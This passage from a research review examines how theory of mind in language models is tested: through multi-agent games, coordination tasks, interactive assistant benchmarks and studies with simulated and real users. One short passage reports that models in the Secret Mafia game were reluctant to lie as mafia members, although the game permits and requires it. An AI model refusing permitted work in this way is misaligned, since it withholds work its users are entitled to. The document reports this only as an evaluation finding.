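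Every kind of partner has drawbacks. Copies of the same model share habits and associations, so they may agree without understanding each other, or get in each other's way by making the same choice. Scripted players behave predictably, which lets researchers calculate the best reply, but a simple script has no beliefs to infer. People have beliefs and are the partners who matter in most uses of AI. But they differ from one another, learn during the test, and may compensate for a bad teammate, so researchers need many participants to get a reliable score.

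*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) reduces the dependence on a single partner by having ten models play 22 games in every role against one another, never against themselves, and also calculates what random play would achieve. It is still hard to say what the ratings measure. In games with hidden roles, such as Werewolf, the ratings correlated at 0.90 and 0.87 with two static theory-of-mind tests, ToMBench and FANToM, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. They correlated almost as strongly with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning, at 0.81 and 0.76. With only ten models, these differences are too small to show that the games measure theory of mind in particular. The smallest model came last overall but first in three games, including one about bluffing past an inspector.

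Specific behaviour within a game may be more informative than the result. In Chameleon, every player except one knows a secret word, and each gives a clue that should show they know it without revealing it. The share of games in which a model's players kept the word out of their clues correlated at 0.85 with scores on FANToM, a test of tracking who knows what in a conversation. A similar measure in the game Spyfall correlated with FANToM at 0.91. Both measures correlated less strongly with the general tests, at 0.34 to 0.51. One would expect this pattern if keeping a secret depends on remembering who doesn't know it, although ten models are a small sample.

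### Losing for reasons unrelated to minds

Players can also lose because they break the rules. Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026), in *MindGames*, analysed a competition with 944 AI agents from 76 teams. The agents played four games:

- In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among three battlefields.
- In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, the players talk before each decision.
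- In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate find certain words on a board.
- In Secret Mafia, villagers try to discover which players secretly belong to the mafia.

The games treat invalid moves differently, which affects how often errors appear in the records:

| Game | What happens after an invalid move | Final-stage games with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | One retry, then the player forfeits | 8.5% |
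| Prisoner's dilemma | The program enters "cooperate" instead | 0% |
| Codenames | The game ends at once | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | One retry, then a forfeit, though the program corrects some errors | 50.3% |

None of the recorded errors was a wrong belief about another player's mind. In Codenames, all of them were illegal clues that gave away a hidden word. In Colonel Blotto, players used the wrong format or sent more troops than they had. In Secret Mafia, some tried to protect players who had already left the game. The count of zero errors for the prisoner's dilemma is misleading because a player who fails to produce a valid move is recorded as choosing to cooperate.

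Such errors also distort the winners' scores. The highest-ranked agent in the small-model division of Secret Mafia made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but at least one opponent made an error in 129 of them, and 61 ended because an opponent forfeited. For the top agents, games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with eight to twelve for a full game, which left little time to work out who was lying. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rankings in this game mainly reflect the ability to survive other players' mistakes. They suggest reading any ranking this way if more than about 30% of games contain errors and games that end early typically do so before the halfway point. The competition took place in 2025, and the small-model division admitted only models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, so current leading models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

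Several teams reported that their models were reluctant to lie when they belonged to the mafia, even though the game requires it. A model that refuses to deceive may lose even if it understands the rules and correctly infers what the villagers believe.

Labash and colleagues' experiment shows how movement alone can cause failure. They used labels to train a version of their network to judge whether the dominant agent could see the food, without having to move. With a map-like view, the network was right more than 90% of the time after four passes through the data. With a view from the agent's own position, it reached only about 83% after twenty passes. But when the agent had to walk to the food, the only version that learned well was the one that saw and moved relative to its own position. The map-like view had made the judgement easier, but it also made it harder for the agent to turn that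 judgement into steps. Anyone who looked only at the final rewards would have wrongly concluded that the view from the agent's own position makes it easier to work out what a rival sees.

### A word game with three states of knowledge

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tried to address both objections with a game that is simple to play but requires attention to who knows what. A Schelling point is an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. In the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task, two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words in random order, and they win if they choose the same word.

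In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The researchers change only what the players know about each other, and tell both players who knows what. The last column gives the choices of a program that picks the word most closely related to every profession in its instructions:

| Condition | Who knows the other's profession? | Expected word | Choices by word association |
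|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Both players | Stitches | Stitches and stitches |
| Asymmetric | Only the tailor | Scalpel | Stitches and scalpel |
| Zero knowledge | Neither player | Bicycle | Fabric and scalpel |

Word association is enough in the symmetric condition because both sets of instructions mention both professions, and "stitches" suits both. The program doesn't have to consider what its partner knows. Word association fails in the asymmetric condition because the tailor has to realise that the surgeon cannot know to look for a word they share, and the surgeon has to expect the tailor to take this into account. In the zero-knowledge condition, both players have to ignore their own profession and choose the word unrelated to either one.

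Fourteen models each played ten scenarios in each condition with each of three prompts, for a total of 1,260 games. The prompts were a request for only a word, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and an instruction to think about what the other player knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the symmetric and asymmetric conditions, but had difficulty in the zero-knowledge condition except with the third prompt. Most of the other models, which were generally much smaller, succeeded in only 20% to 30% of asymmetric games. In the zero-knowledge condition, they almost always failed with the first two prompts, and most succeeded in 10% to 30% of games with the third. Each of these rates is based on only ten games per model and prompt.

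The researchers then used a language model to sort each piece of written reasoning into one of four levels: no reasoning about the other player, reasoning about the other player's behaviour, reasoning about what that player knows or thinks, and reasoning about what that player thinks about the reasoner. The language model also checked whether the reasoning fitted the facts in the instructions, and classified the errors in failed games.

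This analysis helps address both objections. In the symmetric condition, some models succeeded without considering the other player's knowledge, and this was more common among models that did badly overall. In the asymmetric condition, the most common errors were ignoring or misstating what the other player knew, so those failures did involve reasoning about mental states. In many other failed games, the models tracked everyone's knowledge correctly but still chose the wrong word.

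The design also has weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios, judged the reasoning and got the best score, so the expected words may match its own word associations. The study tested no people, so it is unclear whether a real tailor and surgeon would settle on "bicycle". Every model also played only with copies of itself.

Players could also win the game by following a convention. Two players who always chose the alphabetically first word would match every time, whatever they knew about each other. This is plausible because Yuan and colleagues' agents often sorted targets by name when each agent saw them in a different order. Rocca and colleagues would count such a match as a success only if the players chose the word the researchers expected. But the players' only instruction is to match, so the alphabetical strategy would be sensible.

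### Does it matter how a player succeeds?

Researchers also disagree about whether a player that succeeds by such means lacks anything. Riemer and colleagues define functional theory of mind by regret, which measures how well a player adapts to its partners, regardless of how it chooses its moves. On this view, a shortcut that worked with every partner would be no worse than reasoning about beliefs.

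Aru and colleagues instead want researchers to look inside the network and remove the part that seems to represent another agent's mental state, as Doering and colleagues did with beliefs and desires. Finding the information there is not enough. Labash and colleagues could tell from the internal activity of three of their four kinds of agent whether the dominant agent saw the food, but only one kind did well at the task.

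Hu and colleagues distinguish three increasingly strong claims about a model: that it matches people's answers, that it matches the computation behind them, and that this computation uses a theory of how mental states cause actions to infer mental states from actions. They think tests should examine the computation, because nobody can list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. They also warn that a model can answer correctly without inferring mental states, or fail for unrelated reasons. It may correctly say that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens, or it may fail because a task demands too much memory or physical reasoning. Games add many such demands, including rules, scoring and long records of past moves.

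Much of this disagreement is about the purpose of the test. Hu and colleagues accept that a model whose mistakes could harm users should have to succeed however complicated the situation is, but argue that a scientific test should isolate the ability it claims to measure. Regret is a suitable measure for choosing a model to work with a known set of partners, but how the model succeeds matters more for judging whether its success will carry over to new ones.

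Testing a model in new situations can provide evidence about how it works without inspecting the network's internals. Hu and colleagues recommend the approach used in the AGENT benchmark. A model might learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The test then shows a character going through a hole in a barrier instead of around it. The character is still saving effort, but a rule about bridges no longer helps. Adding a wall to Labash and colleagues' grid would serve the same purpose.

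### Controls for a convincing test

No single control answers both objections. A convincing interactive test would need to do the following:

- Include players that make random moves, follow a script or simply count past moves, as Riemer and colleagues' learning program did. If they score as well as the model, success does not require theory of mind.
- Change what the partner knows while keeping the rules, rewards and options the same, so that the best choice changes only for someone who takes that knowledge into account.
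- Withhold the partner's past behaviour in some games. A model that learns about its partner from that behaviour should then do worse.
- Add an oracle condition that covers what the partner knows and wants. EnactToM's control run serves a similar purpose.
- Test the model in situations that break likely shortcuts, with new obstacles, names or orders of presentation.
- Use several kinds of partner, including people, and report the results for each. Wang and colleagues provide a fixed set of opponents from their competition, so that later agents can face the same ones.
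- Report who made invalid moves and how many games finished without any, and never replace an invalid move with one that has a meaning in the game.
- Give people the same task, to check that they find the expected answers sensible.
- Examine how the model reached its choices, using judges that are not among the models being compared, and remove parts of the network where researchers have access to them.

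The Schelling task changes only what the players know, as required, but each model plays only with copies of itself. *MindGames* uses varied opponents and records errors carefully, but without an oracle condition it can't separate poor inference from poor planning.

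## Do gains on static tests help people who use AI?

Developers who raise a model's scores on theory-of-mind tests presumably hope it will also serve its users better. Gong and colleagues tested this with two models. They applied techniques that had raised scores on static tests, then looked at how the models did in conversation.

### Four ways to raise a score

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024. The techniques were:

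- **Foresee and reflect**, the prompt about characters' likely problems that raised GPT-4's score on Thinking for Doing.
- **Perspective-taking**, a prompt with two steps. The model picks out the parts of a story that a character knows about, then answers from those parts alone.
- **Supervised fine-tuning**, which continues a model's training on ExploreToM's stories and answers.
- **Reinforcement learning**, which follows Lu and colleagues' method of rewarding correct answers to Hi-ToM and ExploreToM questions. Restrictions on fine-tuning GPT-4o meant that only Llama could receive it.

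All four techniques were designed for stories about other people, so Gong and colleagues adapted them. In the training stories, they replaced the main character's name with "I". One printed example asks which room Liam will search for a letter opener. The story has only one room, so a model can use the shortcut that Zhong and colleagues found in this dataset.

The prompts changed more. The new perspective-taking prompt requires the model to judge how much the user knows, what they want and what information they lack, then fit its answer to that. This is sensible advice for any assistant, but it has little in common with predicting where Sally will look in a false-belief test.

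The researchers checked whether the adapted techniques still raised static scores. Most of the gains were small. On a first-person version of Hi-ToM, GPT-4o rose from 49.0% to between 50.7% and 52.0%, and Llama from 33.5% to between 37.5% and 38.8%. On ToMi, perspective-taking appears to have lowered both models' scores slightly. The one large gain came from reinforcement learning, which raised Llama's ToMi score from 60.5% to 80.6%. Llama with reinforcement learning is therefore the most informative case, because most other versions had little improvement to carry over into conversation.

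### Mathematics, coding and editing

For tasks with a definite goal, Gong and colleagues used two existing benchmarks with simulated users. ChatBench turns exam questions in subjects such as mathematics, physics and moral reasoning into conversations, and the score is the share of correct final answers. CollabLLM provided 100 coding tasks and 100 documents to edit.

The emotional support test used 300 cases from each of two collections, MentalChat16K and Emotional Support Conversation (ESC). Each model received scores for seven qualities, including listening, empathy, safety and ethics. The paper does not name the judge, but it was presumably a language model, since there were 600 cases for each of nine model versions.

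The table gives the overall results and the average ranks from a study with real people. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the unaltered model. Lower ranks are better.

| Version | ChatBench | MentalChat16K | ESC | Average rank from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unaltered | 83.18% | 7.37 | 7.36 | 2.53 of 4 |
| Foresee and reflect | 83.43% | 7.58* | 7.54* | 2.48 |
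| Perspective-taking | 82.63% | 7.58* | 7.42* | 2.43 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.31% | 7.40 | 7.47* | 2.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unaltered | 71.38% | 7.37 | 7.45 | 3.09 of 5 |
| Foresee and reflect | 70.98% | 7.39 | 7.50 | 2.97 |
| Perspective-taking | 69.85% | 7.49* | 7.53* | 2.88 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.62% | 7.36 | 7.39* | 2.98 |
| Reinforcement learning | 70.81% | 7.38 | 7.39* | 3.08 |

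No technique significantly improved performance on any goal-directed task. Changes in overall ChatBench scores ranged from −1.76 to +0.25 points. The only significant change within a subject was in physics, where Llama with supervised fine-tuning fell 6.55 points, from 74.76% to 68.21%. But the researchers tested seven altered versions in each of five subjects, making 35 comparisons, with a one-sided threshold of 5%. Even if the techniques had no effect, one or two of these comparisons would probably show a significant fall. The physics result is therefore weak evidence that the training did harm.

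In coding, Llama's pass rate rose by about one percentage point after reinforcement learning and fell by about four after supervised fine-tuning. There were so few tasks that even a real change of five points would be hard to distinguish from chance. The results make a large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

### Emotional support

On emotional support, GPT-4o improved significantly in five of its six overall comparisons, by 0.06 to 0.21 points. The largest gain on a single quality was in listening, which rose from 6.77 to 7.26 with perspective-taking. Llama also gained from perspective-taking, but both kinds of training lowered its ethics scores, and reinforcement learning lowered them by as much as 0.40 points.

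Gong and colleagues conclude that the techniques help with empathy but not with reaching goals. Part of this contrast may come from their choice of statistical tests. They compared two versions' support scores case by case, which makes small differences easier to detect. For ChatBench and document editing, they used a test that ignores which results belong to the same question.

The gains may also come from an instruction about tone rather than from better theory of mind. The foresee-and-reflect prompt includes the instruction "Maintain a helpful, engaging, and supportive tone", which could raise an empathy score by itself. A fairer comparison would give the unaltered model the same instruction without the steps about the user's needs.

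### What a hundred people noticed

The researchers recruited 100 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and assigned half to each model family. Each person chose one of six topics, such as a breakup or sleep problems, and had a three-round conversation about it. In every round, they ranked anonymous replies from all the versions in their assigned model family, and the conversation continued from the reply they liked best.

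People showed no consistent preference among the versions of either model. Kendall's W measures how much people's rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.015 for the GPT-4o versions and 0.004 for the Llama versions, and neither value differed significantly from zero. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a W of 0.10, but it could have missed a weaker shared preference. Llama with reinforcement learning, which had gained 20 points on ToMi, came first in 11.3% of rankings, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered Llama.

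The participants' comments help explain the disagreement. Some wanted sympathy before advice, while others found this long-winded and preferred a short list of things to do. Several objected when a model recommended professional help or a crisis line just because they said they felt "down". Others complained that the models repeated advice they had already tried, or that they "just jump into solutions" instead of asking questions first. o3 failed in a similar way in Moore and colleagues' persuasion game, where it didn't find out what its partner knew.

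However, the study compared single replies more than whole conversations, so the models got little credit for asking questions. A good question may improve a reply two turns later, but people ranked each reply immediately, and every version then continued from the same winning reply.

### How far to trust simulated users

Gong and colleagues did not repeat the goal-directed tasks with people, because they considered the simulated versions well established. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for caution about relying on simulated users. In that study, 451 people played customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, and 31 language models then played the same role. The same AI agent served all the customers, and it succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

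The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. GPT-4o, which played them, was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and wrote short messages in 1.0%, compared with 29.0%. It also tended to give all the details at once, where a real customer might just ask for help with a return. This matters more for a test of theory of mind than the inflated success rate does, because an assistant that is given all the details has little to infer, so a real improvement in understanding users might not show up in the score.

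The error can go in either direction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. It was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

Simulators do better when they have more information about the person they are imitating. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), which covers mathematics tutoring and document creation, simulators with a profile of the user's background and writing style gave assistants ratings that had a correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings. Gong and colleagues' tasks are more like these than like customer service, so their results with simulated users still provide some evidence.

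Model judges have biases too. When GPT-5.1 rated the customer-service conversations, it scored the agent as more human-like than the participants had, by 55% of the length of the scale. Overrating every version by the same amount would not affect Gong and colleagues' comparisons, but giving higher scores to a certain style of sympathy would. That bias might explain why GPT-4o's scores improved while people saw no clear difference.

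### Does modelling the user matter in mathematics?

A mathematics exam question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so a better idea of what the user thinks may not help. CollabLLM's coding and editing tasks are a better test because the user's opening request leaves out some requirements. The lack of improvement on these tasks is therefore harder to attribute to the request already containing everything needed.

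Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, nevertheless improved performance on all three kinds of task by training a model on conversations instead of stories. Their assistant, a small Qwen3 model, can ask a question or prepare an answer in private:

1. It writes a draft and predicts how the user will reply.
2. A fixed set of rules classifies the predicted reply as satisfied or dissatisfied.
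3. If the reply is dissatisfied, the assistant revises the draft, up to three times, before showing it.

During training, a larger Qwen3 model plays the user. The assistant predicts the user's reply to each draft, and the actual reply serves as the label, so nobody has to label what the user believes. Reinforcement learning rewards success on the task and slightly penalises the effort the user has to make.

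Mathematics accuracy rose to 79.6%, compared with 74.1% for a model with reinforcement learning but no private drafts. In coding, the share of unit tests passed rose from 48.9% to 51.1%, which is within the margin of error. Learning to predict the user accounted for only part of the mathematics gain, since a version with drafts but no prediction training scored 77.8%. With the effort penalty removed from both versions, prediction training made a larger difference, raising mathematics accuracy from 77.2% to 82.2%. Prediction training also raised the score in the other four comparisons, two in coding and two in writing, and reduced the number of replies users had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing.

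These results show that anticipating a reply can help with goal-directed work, but they are weaker evidence about inferring mental states. The simulated user in the mathematics task has reference information and points out mistakes, so the assistant may be able to predict its reply largely by checking the solution. The trained assistant also stopped asking questions entirely in the mathematics task, though questions still made up about a third of its actions in the writing task. Zeng and colleagues call for a study with human users.

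### The same tasks, static and interactive

Gong and colleagues compared versions of a model, but their static and interactive tests covered different subjects. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 120 tasks in both formats. In the interactive version, the model is an assistant in smart glasses worn by a simulated person in a 3D building. It sees what the person sees and can help only by talking. The person, played by Gemini 3.1 Pro, carries out its advice. The model passes if every required object ends up in the right state.

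The researchers made the static version by cutting each recording just before the assistant had to answer or decide. The model saw the images up to that point and answered one question, and a judge compared its answer with a reference answer. In one task, a person is about to put dough in the oven. The question is whether to interrupt, and the correct response is to say that the dough needs a shallow cross cut in it first.

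The conversion removes several difficulties. The model no longer has to notice that this is the moment to speak, because the question tells it so. It also doesn't have to put its advice in a form the person can follow, see what happens next or recover from a mistake. These are the averages for the eight models tested in both formats, calculated from the published scores:

| Kind of task | Static question | Static | Interactive |
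|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | What is the next useful instruction? | 43.8% | 12.5% |
| Planning | What is the full plan? | 48.1% | 18.8% |
| Helping a blind person | What is the next useful instruction? | 52.5% | 31.3% |
| Decision | What is the answer or best choice? | 65.0% | 60.6% |
| Prevention | Should the person stop, and why? | 67.5% | 28.1% |
| Finding | Where is the object? | 46.9% | 26.3% |
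| All tasks | | 54.0% | 29.6% |

Every model scored lower overall on the interactive test than on the static one. Claude Fable 5.1, the best on both, fell from 61.7% to 41.7%. The gap nearly disappeared on decisions, which often depend on a single judgement, and Claude Fable 5.1 did better on them interactively (85% against 70%). Static scores were a poor guide to how often a model would succeed interactively, but they predicted the models' rough order reasonably well, with a rank correlation of about 0.78 between the two formats.

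Much of the gap probably comes from task length. If an assistant gives the right instruction 80% of the time and can't recover from errors, it will complete a six-step task in about 26% of attempts (0.8⁶). Most failures also began with the model misreading the scene or forgetting what had happened (70% to 86% of first errors, depending on the model), rather than misunderstanding the person.

Communication is closer to theory of mind, because useful advice depends on what the listener can see and do. GLM 5.3 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 had almost the same average across nine abilities, but GLM scored ten points lower on communication and completed 30.0% of tasks, compared with 41.7% for Claude. Two models are too few to show that communication caused the difference in task completion.

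Simulating the person is less of a problem here than in customer service, because the role consists mainly of following instructions. When Wang, Wen and colleagues had three people replace Gemini in this role for 36 tasks with four of the assistants, average pass rates differed by at most 6.5 percentage points. But the assistant has little reason to work out what a person wants, or whether they trust it, if they have agreed to follow instructions.

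### Tests built around users' needs

*Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should begin with the users. In existing benchmarks, people mostly write the questions or provide a human score for comparison, but nobody asks them what they would want from a model that understood them. Psychologists designed many of the original tasks to identify difficulties in children's social reasoning, and a task that does this well may not show what makes a good assistant.

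Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that how theory of mind affects a model's behaviour may matter more in practice than whether the model has it. Some behaviour that people value in a friend may be unwelcome in a machine. An assistant that guesses a user's thoughts too accurately could feel intrusive, and one that mirrors emotions too well could seem manipulative. Someone using a navigation app may just want the route. They therefore propose studying what people want in each kind of application and using the findings to design measures. The complaints about crisis lines in Gong and colleagues' study are the sort of evidence they have in mind.

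User satisfaction does not prove that a model has inferred the user's mental state. A warm, well-organised reply may please almost anyone, including people the model has misunderstood, while a model that correctly infers that someone is avoiding a hard decision may get a low rating for saying so. Hu and colleagues warn that models can succeed or fail for unintended reasons. Wang, Zhou and colleagues make a similar criticism of psychological tests, noting that the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test measures emotion recognition rather than theory of mind. Both criticisms would also apply to satisfaction ratings.

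Satisfaction isn't a reliable measure of task success either. In the customer-service study, people rated 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures as successful. They rated a third of the conversations it had passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement comes from faults in the check, which cannot recognise a correct refusal, for example. But a developer who used only one of the two measures would judge the same agent differently depending on which one they chose.

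Wang, Zhou and colleagues also propose a measure that is closer to inference. People often misunderstand each other at first and correct themselves as they talk, so a test could count the turns a model needs to reach an accurate view of what the user thinks, or track how its guesses improve with feedback. This would reward a model for asking the questions that Gong and colleagues' participants wanted. But someone would have to establish what the user really thought, and the user's own account may not be reliable.
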